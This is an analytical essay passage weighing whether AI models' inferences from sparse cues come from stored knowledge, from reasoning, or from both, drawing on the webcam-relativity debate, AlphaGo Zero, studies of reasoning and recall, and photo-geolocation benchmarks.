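Two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against Newton's theory of gravity, because they fall in parallel rather than towards each other. They do attract each other, but for two 100-gram apples half a metre apart the force is about 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons. With no other force acting, each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, apparently because of a slip in dividing by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. When Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 18th century, he needed a 160 kg ball, a very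 sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

General relativity is even harder to support. The early evidence for it over Newton's theory was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the bending of starlight near the Sun by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers measured during an eclipse. The grass doesn't help much, because how far a blade bends depends on its weight relative to its stiffness, so a blade twice as heavy and twice as stiff would bend just as far.

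titotal had also played a trick on readers. The apple and grass pictures in the post were computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that inferred general relativity from those two images would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Solomonoff induction does not avoid this problem. If two hypotheses give the same probability to every pixel, the pixels don't change the odds between them. Suppose general relativity takes 300 more bits to specify than a constant downward acceleration. The odds of general relativity to constant acceleration then start at about 1 to 10^90 and stay there until some observation favours general relativity. Sterkenburg's bound guarantees good predictions, which the constant-acceleration rule already makes for falling apples.

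### How far the replies go

One commenter argued that titotal had treated Newton's theory as the default without justification. Both theories predict very nearly an inverse-square force in ordinary conditions, so observing one would not favour either. The preference has to come from the prior, and to a mind fluent in the geometry of curved spaces, Einstein's equation might seem just as simple:

R_μν − ½Rg_μν + Λg_μν = κT_μν

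titotal answered that Newton's law takes fewer symbols and less code, and that anyone simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory and just write F = mg. The commenter replied that this confuses a simple law with a law that is easy to compute. Under Solomonoff's definition, each has a point. Running time costs nothing, so the slowness of a relativistic simulation doesn't count against it. But a hypothesis has to output the actual pixels, so any extra code for solving the equations does count.

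titotal later conceded that general relativity may well have been the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the laws of electromagnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant. An AI with three frames knows none of this, and the commenter said he wasn't defending the three-frame claim anyway. So this reply succeeds against the assumption that Newton's theory is naturally simpler than Einstein's, but it doesn't make either of them simpler than F = mg.

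Others objected that a real image contains far more than the position of an apple. Shadows reveal a light source, drops of water on the apple's skin bend light, and the lens may separate colours at the edges. One commenter thought light would be a better starting point than the apple's fall, since optical effects might lead to the equations of electromagnetism and from there to relativity. titotal replied that a webcam records only three totals for each pixel, through colour filters whose properties the AI doesn't know, so the AI could not recover a spectrum.

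This objection is convincing for ordinary facts about the scene, because a strong reasoner could probably infer a great deal about its shape and lighting from one detailed photo. The objection is much weaker for gravity. Relativistic corrections to an apple's fall are roughly one part in a billion, so the extra megabytes give more detail about the apple and its surroundings but no evidence for Einstein over Newton.

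A related reply is that there are few short programs, so it takes little data to pick one out. One commenter guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory would take less than a kilobyte to specify, while a few images supply megabytes. There are fewer than 2^8,001 programs of up to 8,000 bits (a kilobyte), so about 8,000 well-chosen bits could single one out. Another commenter pointed out that the laws would be a small part of a program that outputs the video, which must also specify a planet with apples on it and a camera pointing at one of them. A reasoner that penalises all this complexity equally might prefer stranger laws that produce the pixels more simply. The first commenter thought that a megabyte would cover everything besides the laws.

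Even if that is right, no physical computer could try 2^8,000 (about 10^2,408) programs. A real reasoner would need shortcuts to find the promising ones. People got their shortcuts from long experience of this world, and a machine that starts from nothing would have to get them somewhere else.

The most interesting reply starts from the fact that apples exist. Apples and grass depend on chemistry, which depends on physics that Newton's laws don't supply. A reasoner that could simulate whole universes might find that few simple sets of laws produce living things that build cameras, and that ours is one of them. Yudkowsky similarly describes the theoretical limit as a search through all universes with simple physics. titotal answers that rendered apples need no chemistry, but somebody had to make the renderings, so a complete theory would still have to account for a world with people in it.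 The reply may well be right about an ideal reasoner, but it requires simulating universes, so it has little bearing on any machine that people could build.

A weaker reading of the third-frame claim is probably true. A superintelligence might be considering millions of hypotheses, including general relativity. But it would then have arrived at the theory mainly through mathematics, just as Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces long before Einstein used it. A reasoner may be able to invent a theory without any observations, but it needs observations that rival theories fail to predict before it has good reason to believe the theory.

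### Attempts to decode alien messages

Users of the forum LessWrong have tried the decoding part of the story. In a 2022 contest, participants received a file of numbers and had to find the short program that generated it. The program kept a queue of numbers. If the next two, a and b, both had absolute values below 2, it removed them and added ab + 1, a − b and b − a to the end. Otherwise it removed one number and added half of it. Participants solved the puzzle in two days, although the organiser had allowed two weeks. One early step was to recognise that the file stored decimal numbers in a standard format, which they knew from human computers and could not have expected from aliens.

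The quick solution prompted a harder puzzle on the same forum, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*. Its program was about as long and complex as the first, but its author expected to be shocked if anyone solved it. The author thought the first puzzle had been too easy because each number was a simple function of at most two earlier ones. An ideal reasoner would consider two programs of the same length about equally plausible before seeing any data, however long they take to run. The second puzzle was evidently much harder for people, although the file contained enough information in principle to solve it. The difficulty was in searching for the right program, which more intelligence would make easier.

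In other cases, the data don't contain the answer. In a related discussion, one participant described a file of readings from a pressure sensor. A clever analyst might work out how the numbers are arranged, but the file might not show whether they are in kilopascals or pounds per square inch. The analyst would then have to see the sensor's documentation or experiment with it.

### The chimp and the helicopter

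In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offered o3's photo guesses as evidence on the broader question of whether a superintelligence could do things that seem like magic to us. Sceptics say that however smart a machine is, it can't do the physically impossible. The other side answers that we may be poor judges of what is impossible. A chimp in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Sceptics can reply that humans, unlike chimps, have imagination. We can't build starships, but we can tell stories about them, so perhaps a greater intelligence would only do things we can already imagine.

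Watching o3, Alexander felt for the first time like the chimp looking at the helicopter. His reaction is evidence that o3 did more with such photos than he had thought possible, but it is weak evidence about how o3 did it, because a large store of learned regularities would look just as magical to someone who couldn't see it.

Alexander qualified the comparison at the end of the same post. Sam Patterson, the expert player, had lost to o3 only narrowly, and some people did better than o3 on the same images. Alexander wasn't sure what to make of this. He found those images too easy, and Patterson hadn't used Piper's long prompt, though on Goedecke's later test it would not have helped. But he was somewhat reassured that o3 seemed to use cues people can understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky, and that it failed on pictures that really were impossible to place.

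The qualification matters more than the first impression, because a chimp has no idea what makes a helicopter work, whereas people know that rocks and plants vary from place to place, even if few have learned how. On that evidence, o3's skill was more like that of an extremely well-travelled expert than something as incomprehensible to people as a helicopter is to a chimp. Alexander wondered whether he had reached a saner view or was just getting used to things that would have amazed him a few weeks earlier.

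### What today's models can show

No current model can test the webcam claim directly, because general relativity is in the training data. One of titotal's commenters asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to imagine that it was a superintelligence that knew no physics and was watching an apple fall. It soon suggested a universal force pulling objects with mass towards the centre of the Earth. A video of a falling apple doesn't show that the Earth exists or has a centre, so GPT-4 was repeating a theory it already knew, despite the instruction to imagine knowing no physics.

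The same applies to the beach photo and the column. o3 had learned from an enormous number of images and texts before it saw Piper's photo, so its success is weak evidence about what a reasoner could do starting with only a webcam. Its failures don't refute Yudkowsky either, since he never claimed that present systems were close to the ideal. Experiments in which models must discover physical laws come closer to testing his claim if the laws are invented and appear in no textbook.

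Supporters of the view can still argue that getting so much out of shared data is a form of intelligence. Millions of people can read Piper's columns, but few could recognise her from one unsigned paragraph. Claude did, unlike its two rivals, although all three companies had access to much the same public web. The companies don't publish their training data, so Claude may have seen more of her work, or the models may have learned different things from similar material.

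If it is the latter, Yudkowsky's more modest claim, that people don't use most of the information in their observations, gains some support, because a better learner would have found patterns in Piper's published columns that her readers missed. But it would have found them in a large body of her writing, so the result would show that intelligence can get more out of many observations, not that it needs only a few.

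## The view that reasoning searches and combines stored knowledge

A third view holds that these inferences use both stored knowledge and reasoning. On this view, training supplies the knowledge, and test-time reasoning retrieves it, combines it and checks the result. With Willison's El Granada photo, for example, o3 needed stored knowledge to recognise a Californian number plate, and may have needed reasoning to weigh that clue with the others.

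This loose version of the view is hard to disagree with, since almost any answer could combine reasoning and stored knowledge. The view is useful only if it includes an account of how much each contributes, and in which cases. Game programs are a good first example because their makers can switch the reasoning off.

### Go and Hex programs with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, plays the board game Go by combining a neural network with a search. The network looks at a position, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The search then explores possible continuations:

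1. From the current position, it follows moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network favours and the search has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network estimates who is winning there.
3. It adds that estimate to the average score of every move on the path.
4. After many such simulations, the program plays the move that the search tried most often.

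The network's immediate choice is amortized inference. The search is test-time reasoning, though it works through board positions instead of written steps.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero with five seconds of thinking time per move and again with no search, when it just played its network's most probable move. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games, and a gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1, if the Elo formula holds over so wide a range. But the network was strong even without search. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 using search on 176 graphics processors. By the same formula, the network alone would win about 37% of its games against AlphaGo Fan.

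These ratings don't fully separate knowledge from search, because much of the finished network's stored knowledge came from earlier searches. Over 40 days the program played 29 million games against itself. Training adjusted the network to predict both the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. The improved network then made the next searches stronger.

None of this required records of human play. DeepMind (2017) explained that earlier versions first trained on thousands of human games, while AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. It later beat AlphaGo Master, a version with almost the same design that did use human games, by 89 games to 11. Within Go, then, a program can do without anyone else's observations, much as Yudkowsky's view would suggest, although AlphaGo Zero still needed millions of games, which it could produce itself.

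Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well training can replace search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a board and the first to connect their two sides wins. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved copies at different stages of training, and varied how many positions the search could examine, from 1 to 512. On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training compute needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, for example about 10 positions per move instead of 150. More training can't reduce the search any further once it is down to a single position.

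Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. This is also why amortized inference is useful when similar questions recur. The rate at which search replaces training was measured in one small game, and we shouldn't expect the same rate for photographs. But the result shows that two programs can play equally well with very different mixtures of training and search, so we can't infer the mixture from the quality of an answer.

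### What the rules of a game add

AlphaGo Zero's search has an advantage over a photo locator because Silver and colleagues gave the program perfect knowledge of the rules of Go. The search uses the rules to work out the exact position after any sequence of moves and to score finished games. The network's estimates of who is winning can be wrong, but looking further ahead can expose the mistake, for instance by finding a reply that captures a group of stones the network had evaluated as safe. The search can thus generate new evidence about a move before the opponent plays.

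No comparable rules connect a hillside to its coordinates. If o3 suspects that a photo shows Nepal, it can't calculate what the next valley would look like and compare that with the photo. It can enlarge part of the photo, which may reveal detail it had missed, and recall what it has learned about Nepalese rock. If that knowledge is wrong, thinking for longer may only repeat the error. With the Mekong photo, for example, o3 needed a better idea of how often the river is still brown, which more deduction would not have provided.

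Some parts of the problem have exact rules, such as the geometry of shadows. A model with access to maps or Street View could also check its guess, but it would then be making new observations. Mathematics and programming are much closer to Go, because a program can test many of the answers. A model's success with long chains of reasoning in those subjects is therefore weak evidence that reasoning for as long would help as much with a photo.

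### Thinking as an aid to memory

Reasoning can help even when there is nothing to deduce, because a model may have stored a fact and still fail to produce it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested this with Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with or without written reasoning. They asked 2,000 factual questions, most of which require a single fact, and collected up to 100 answers to each. With reasoning on, all three models got more of the questions right at least once, in some cases nearly twice as many. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking problems into parts probably wasn't the main cause of the improvement.

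To test whether length alone helps, they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on the first set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the second. Writing the sentence only once helped less. The extra length evidently lets the network do more computation before answering, even when the words are useless. But filler never fully matched real reasoning, and on the first set its benefit declined once it exceeded about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

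The content of the reasoning helped too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit that reasoning gave over repeated attempts, and worked considerably better than filler of the same length. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning and named the seventh king with filler. Given a list of the other kings, it correctly named Birendra.

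The facts a model recalls while reasoning can also be false. On the first set, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

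Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, asked whether thinking helps more with obscure facts. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question, without thinking. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To count as known, it had to pass the same threshold on four questions without the passage, two of which ran in the opposite direction. (One might ask where Oasis played their first gig, for example, and a reversed one which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.)

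For Gemini-3-Pro, they compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth:

| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts known without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain from thinking | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

The model had stored nearly all the obscure facts but often couldn't retrieve them, and thinking helped most where retrieval was worst. This is partly because obscure facts left more room for improvement. Thinking made up about 73% of the shortfall for popular facts but only 55% for obscure ones. Page views are also an imperfect measure of how often the model saw a fact in training, and even an obscure Wikipedia fact is better documented than most hillsides a model might have to locate from a photo.

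The reversed questions may be closer to sparse-cue inference. A byline usually comes before an article, so naming the author from the text reverses the usual order. GPT-5 could correctly answer questions about 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and thinking raised these figures by 12 and 19 points. These results concern facts about bands rather than prose style, so they only suggest that thinking might help identify authors.

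In models designed for thinking, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. Calderon and colleagues concluded that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve knowledge it already has. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models do not recall facts as well as they could, and that further training can improve their recall.

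A model's stored knowledge also includes methods. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated which training documents most influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For simple mathematics questions, they usually didn't, but the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type, often because they demonstrated the method in formulas or code. This is evidence that reasoning also draws on training, at least in those two fairly small models.

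### Whether reinforcement learning adds new reasoning

If reasoning only searches and combines knowledge stored during training, it matters whether a model can learn new ways of combining it. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Researchers disagree about whether this adds new abilities or only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

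Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training with a measure called pass@k. The model attempts each problem k times, and a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

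A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 tries.

Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models, the versions before that training. In mathematics, programming and problems with images, the trained models did better with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 tries. To use invented figures, suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%, and after training it solves A on 90% and B never. Its average chance of solving a problem rises from 5.5% to 45% with one try, but falls from about 96% to 50% with 256 tries.

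Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had succeeded through lucky guesses, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. They read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved on one benchmark. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 it solved. They also found that the trained model's solutions were ones the base model was already fairly likely to write. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve, even when many tries were allowed.

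Later work shows the pattern isn't universal. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reproduced it on competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model, whose base version matched the trained version at 64 tries, but the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model never caught up. On logic puzzles, which were probably rarer in the original training data, reinforcement learning extended what both models could solve. The paper also warns that pass@k depends on the settings used to generate the answers.

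Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the most direct counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen the solutions. A base model with 4 billion parameters failed all 100 test puzzles with 128 tries at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because it had no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 further training steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

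The base model failed to write a correct program 12,800 times in a row, so its average success rate was almost certainly below 1 in 4,000. It could still have had a tiny chance of succeeding, but if a tiny chance counts as an existing ability, hardly anything could count as new.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. Reinforcement learning may add no new knowledge but make each step of a solution more reliable. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve a 30-step problem about once in 4.5 million attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed 21% of the time. The model already had the knowledge for every step, but in practice it has gained the ability to solve the problem.

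It is less clear whether models also learn to combine steps in new ways. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models can acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones. They also report that the skill of composing carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped models move from two-part problems to longer ones only if earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without those examples it brought no improvement, even though the model knew the individual operations. *OMEGA* (2025) likewise found that models seldom combined mathematical skills they had learned separately, and that their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy. Sun and colleagues' models also struggled with problems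 that needed a qualitatively different approach.

Together these results suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than make existing solutions more likely. They give much less support to the idea that it lets a model solve any kind of problem by reasoning, since most of the gains came from making known steps reliable or combining them in ways similar to the training problems. The experiments used fairly small models, and the companies that train the largest models don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to repeat the comparison.

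### Four tests that separate the views

The three views lead to different predictions about current models' inferences from sparse cues. Yudkowsky's claim is about an ideal reasoner, so the middle column below shows the predictions that would follow if today's models were already strong reasoners of that kind.

| Test | Mostly stored knowledge | Few observations needed | Reasoning over stored knowledge |
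|---|---|---|---|
| Does accuracy follow exposure? | Closely | Only weakly | Yes, but less closely with more reasoning |
| Does more reasoning effort help? | Hardly at all | Yes, wherever the evidence is sufficient | Mainly where knowledge is hard to retrieve or the model can check its steps |
| Does accuracy survive for subjects absent from training? | Only as far as general regularities reach | Largely | Where the model can build the answer from things it knows |
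| Do the stated reasons match the evidence that produced the answer? | Often not | Mostly | In part |

A fair exposure test would compare places that look equally distinctive but appear in the training data at very different rates. Famous places are often both more distinctive and more photographed, so a model might do better on them for either reason.

One can test the effect of reasoning effort by giving a model the same photos or paragraphs at several effort settings and seeing which answers improve. The filler experiment suggests also replacing the reasoning with meaningless text of the same length. If that raises accuracy just as much, the model benefited from the extra computation, but not from the argument it wrote. The analysis should also account for how much each group of cases could improve, as the comparison of popular and obscure facts shows.

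Researchers can't easily show that a model wasn't trained on something, because companies seldom disclose their data. They can instead use events after the training cutoff or invented puzzles. The question must also contain enough evidence to determine the answer. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking rarely recovers facts that a model hasn't stored, but where a band first played can't be deduced from the band's name. Asking for the latitude of an unfamiliar village from a shadow there is a better test, because the measurements and the date determine the answer.

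Researchers can test a model's stated reasons by changing a clue it cites and checking whether its answer changes, much as Weyand and colleagues covered the palm trees in a photo of Shanghai. If the answer changes only when they alter a detail the model didn't mention, the explanation is wrong. But the words "Let me think." improved recall without explaining anything, so a model with a wrong explanation may still have done useful computation after receiving the question.

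## Evidence from locating photographs

Inference from sparse cues is easiest to study with photographs, because anyone can compare a guess with the true coordinates. No study has run all four tests, and the available studies used different models and pictures. The newest model in any of them is OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Tourist spots and ordinary streets

Alexander's own photos are a small test of whether o3 does better on places that are photographed often. Thousands of trekkers walk the Nepalese trail every year, and o3 placed his unpublished picture of it within a few miles. It failed to locate the house he used to rent in Westland, Michigan, which few people have reason to photograph. According to Astral Codex Ten, o3 guessed that the house was around West 66th Street in Richfield, Minnesota. It assigned a probability of about 70% to the Minneapolis region and only about 10% to Michigan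 and Ontario together.

Alexander looked up West 66th Street and found that it closely resembled his old neighbourhood. So o3's mistake may not have come from a lack of exposure to Michigan. If suburbs in several states look nearly the same, a model that has seen plenty of each could still confuse them. Similar-looking places may also explain why o3 failed to locate the college dorm room and the close-up of a lawn. It did fairly well on a Street View image of an empty plain near the border between Texas and New Mexico, which is not a tourist attraction. It named the right region, the Llano Estacado, but the spot it chose was about 110 miles away.

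One of Alexander's readers ran a more thorough test, which Astral Codex Ten reprinted. The reader removed the metadata from ten photos and gave each to o3 in a separate conversation, using Piper's long prompt:

| Where the reader took the photo | o3's guess | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A resort in Guanacaste, Costa Rica | The same resort, after a follow-up question | None |
| Fort Frederick State Park, Maryland | The same park | None |
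| Jerusalem | Valley of the Cross, Jerusalem, after a follow-up question | Under 1 km |
| Ford Piquette plant, Detroit | Packard building, Detroit | 3 km |
| Gatlinsburg, Tennessee | Atlanta, Georgia | 230 km |
| Spruce Knob, West Virginia | Mount Rogers, Virginia | 280 km |
| College Park, Maryland | Lansing, Michigan | 760 km |
| Six Flags theme park, New Jersey | Southern California | 3,800 km |
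| Buffalo, New York | South Wales | 5,500 km |
| Central Illinois | Honshu, Japan | 10,500 km |

The reader concluded that o3 was accurate at locating photos of tourist destinations where people take many pictures. Alexander looked through many other tests and thought this was the most insightful rule of thumb for what o3 gets right.

However, the rule came after the results, and it doesn't fit all of them. Gatlinburg is a resort town beside a very popular national park, and the Six Flags park draws large crowds. Perhaps o3 chose Southern California because the same company runs a park there. If so, it recognised the kind of place but couldn't tell one park from another, much as with the house in Michigan.

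Alexander then tried two more of his unpublished mountain photos. o3 correctly placed one on the upper slopes of Mount Fuji. It mistook a cropped photo of Mount Olympus for a limestone trail in the American Midwest, and its next four guesses were wrong too. When he gave it the full photo, its first guess was Mont Ventoux in France and its third was Olympus. Alexander thought this fitted the rule because Fuji attracts more tourists than Olympus. But the extra scenery in the full photo also helped, and o3's exposure to Olympus was the same both times.

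The rule works better for places that are rare in English-language photo collections. Another reader tried several unpublished pictures of Siberian streets. When a picture contained a Russian inscription or a flag, o3 correctly placed it in Russia. Otherwise it sometimes named the wrong country, and when it named the right one, its guess was usually thousands of kilometres off. The photo from Kyrgyzstan that o3 placed in Colorado had plenty of rock and vegetation to analyse. When the photographer asked for another attempt, o3 spent seven minutes instead of under two and suggested places in Australia, Europe, New Zealand and Argentina, but nowhere in central Asia.

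A sceptical commenter argued that o3 relied little on the rocks even when it located the Nepal photo. Alexander's photo also showed a flag planted beside a trodden path, and Everest is the obvious first guess for a photo of a flag planted in the high Himalayas. Alexander doubted this explanation because o3's written reasoning was about the trail to Everest Base Camp, which passes through Gorak Shep and close to where he took the photo. He found this more accurate than naming the base camp. But the coordinates o3 gave were closer to the base camp than to the true spot, and the trail is one of the most popular in the Himalayas. I think the commenter's explanation is at least as good as Alexander's, because a prior learned in training about where people plant flags would also lead o3 to that trail.

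### Measured gaps between regions

Informal tests can't show how large these differences are, because people choose which photos to try and which results to post. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a set of 1,200 Street View images, with ten per city. The study gave every image three times to each of four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two smaller open models.

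One set covered 60 of the world's most populous cities. On average, the models named the right city in 52.4% of answers for cities with more than 10 million people and 38.5% for the others. Accuracy was 48.8% for cities with many millionaires and 41.7% for the rest. It was 56.5% for cities in Western Europe, North America and other countries in the same United Nations group, compared with 37.4% for African cities.

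The other set covered the ten largest cities in each of six countries and offers some evidence of how exposure affects the answers. GPT-4o recognised Nigeria in 81% of its answers to Nigerian images but named the right city in only 22%. It answered "Lagos" 131 times out of 300, although Lagos was correct for only 30, and it never named Nnewi or Uyo. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "São Paulo" for 60% of the Brazilian images.

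One would expect this from a strong prior combined with weak clues. If a model can tell that a street is Nigerian but not which city it is in, its best guess is the city that appears most often in Nigerian photos. For ordinary web photos, "Lagos" would often be right. But Huang and colleagues used the same number of images from every city, so guessing this way produced mostly errors in their test.

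They suspected that unbalanced training data caused the regional gaps but did not test this. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, measured the imbalance in three public collections of captioned images that developers use for training. They took captions containing any of 20 common words, such as "house", "beach" and "flag", and used a language model to identify the country each caption referred to. They then discarded pictures that didn't show the named object. Of the captions that indicated a location, 48% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American ones. Countries with larger economies tended to have larger shares (a correlation of 0.82).

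The models mostly did best in the places with the most pictures, but accuracy doesn't closely follow coverage. Africa has about twice South America's share of captions, yet Huang and colleagues found lower accuracy in African cities (37.4%) than in Latin American and Caribbean ones (44.9%). Language may explain part of this, since Basu and colleagues found that South America's share rises to 26.4% among Spanish captions. Accuracy also varies much less than coverage. The three English-speaking countries have roughly 13 times as many located captions as all of Africa, but GPT-4o named the right African city 56% of the time, compared with 83% for the Western group.

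Coverage is therefore a plausible explanation for the gaps, but nobody has shown that it is the main one. More than half of the English captions gave no location, and OpenAI and Google do not disclose whether they trained on these collections. Basu and colleagues did not test how well models locate photos.

A much larger gap appears in EarthWhere, a benchmark that Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Where on Earth?*. Part of it uses 310 photos from online videos in which people work out where a picture comes from. The 188 from the Chinese site Bilibili mostly show China, and the 122 from YouTube mostly show Europe and America. Some answers are coordinates, and others are place names, which earn credit for each correct step from country down to street, up to the first mistake. Without web search, ten models averaged 61.2% on the YouTube place names and 18.5% on the Bilibili ones.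 Qian and colleagues attribute this gap of 42.7 percentage points to regional bias.

But the two sources differ in more than region. Different people chose the puzzles, and one group may have preferred harder ones. The rules gave no credit for anything a hint had already revealed, so naming China earned nothing on a photo that came with the hint "China". The YouTube average also depends on just 26 place-name photos. The scoring rules can't explain the whole gap, because there is also a gap in coordinate accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 1 km on 58% of the YouTube photos and 2% of the Bilibili ones, and within 200 km on 86% and 53%.

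Huang and colleagues suggested testing the role of training data by comparing Chinese and American models on Chinese cities. EarthWhere allows a rough version of this test because two of its ten models, GLM-4.5V and Skywork-R1V3, come from Chinese companies. GLM-4.5V's score was 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the YouTube place names and 75% on the Bilibili ones. For Skywork-R1V3, the figures were 42% and 51%. If poor exposure to China were the main reason for the gap, I would expect the Chinese models to catch up more than that, unless their developers also trained them mostly on English-language web data. I suspect much of the 42.7-point gap comes from harder puzzles.

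### What more reasoning adds

EarthWhere also provides the most direct test of reasoning effort. Qian and colleagues ran three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-5) at low, medium and high effort on the photos with place-name answers. The table averages the three models' scores, in percent, from the paper's full results:

| Photos | Web search | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
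| Bilibili | Off | 23.8 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| Bilibili | On | 21.4 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| YouTube | Off | 74.6 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| YouTube | On | 74.2 | 74.2 | 77.7 |

With search off, the average fell slightly as effort rose. High effort beat low effort in only one of the six combinations of model and photo source, compared with four of six with search on. These differences are small, and one photo changes the score on the 26 YouTube photos by almost 4 points, so more effort could still have helped or hurt modestly. A large benefit would probably have shown up on the roughly 140 Bilibili photos.

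The paper's main text is more favourable to reasoning. It reports that, with search on, moving from low to medium effort raised YouTube scores by an average of 5.9%. That gain depends on a score of 83.1% for GPT-5, but the full results list 83.1% as its score without search and 69.9% as its score with search. Using 69.9% eliminates the gain.

Country guesses benefited no more from extra reasoning effort. Qian and colleagues tested these on 500 panoramas, offering four countries to choose from, usually neighbours. Raising the effort from medium to high increased o3's score by 1.3 points and lowered the score of GPT-5 without search by 2.5 points, or about a dozen panoramas. Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. Given an aerial view of the Chinese port of Dalian, GLM-4.5V considered Dalian, rejected it because the coastline seemed wrong, and answered Xiamen.

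These results don't show what happens without written reasoning, since even low effort involves some. In DeepGuessr, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason at length before answering, nearly matched the leader, OpenAI's reasoning model o1. This is weaker evidence than comparing one model at different effort levels, because these models also differ in their training. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark based on 500 Street View locations, found a wider difference, with GPT-4.1 naming the right country 77.8% of the time and GPT-5 88.4%.

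In EarthWhere, GPT-4o placed 46% of the YouTube photos with coordinates within 1 km of their true location without search, while o4-mini placed only 27% at high reasoning effort. o4-mini is smaller and presumably stores less about the world, and its extra reasoning did not make up for that. When Qian and colleagues let the models search the web, o4-mini rose to 53%, almost level with o3, which hardly improved with search. So o4-mini seems to have lacked information more than the ability to use it.

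Gains from search reflect new observations, and they varied between sets of photos. Across six models, search raised the average place-name score from 21.4% to 22.8% on Bilibili photos and from 72.2% to 76.9% on YouTube photos. It lowered average accuracy on the country panoramas by 1.7%, perhaps because they contain few details to look up. Some of the gains may not reflect skill at using maps and pictures, because the Bilibili and YouTube photos came from public videos that reveal the answer, and a lucky search could have found the video.

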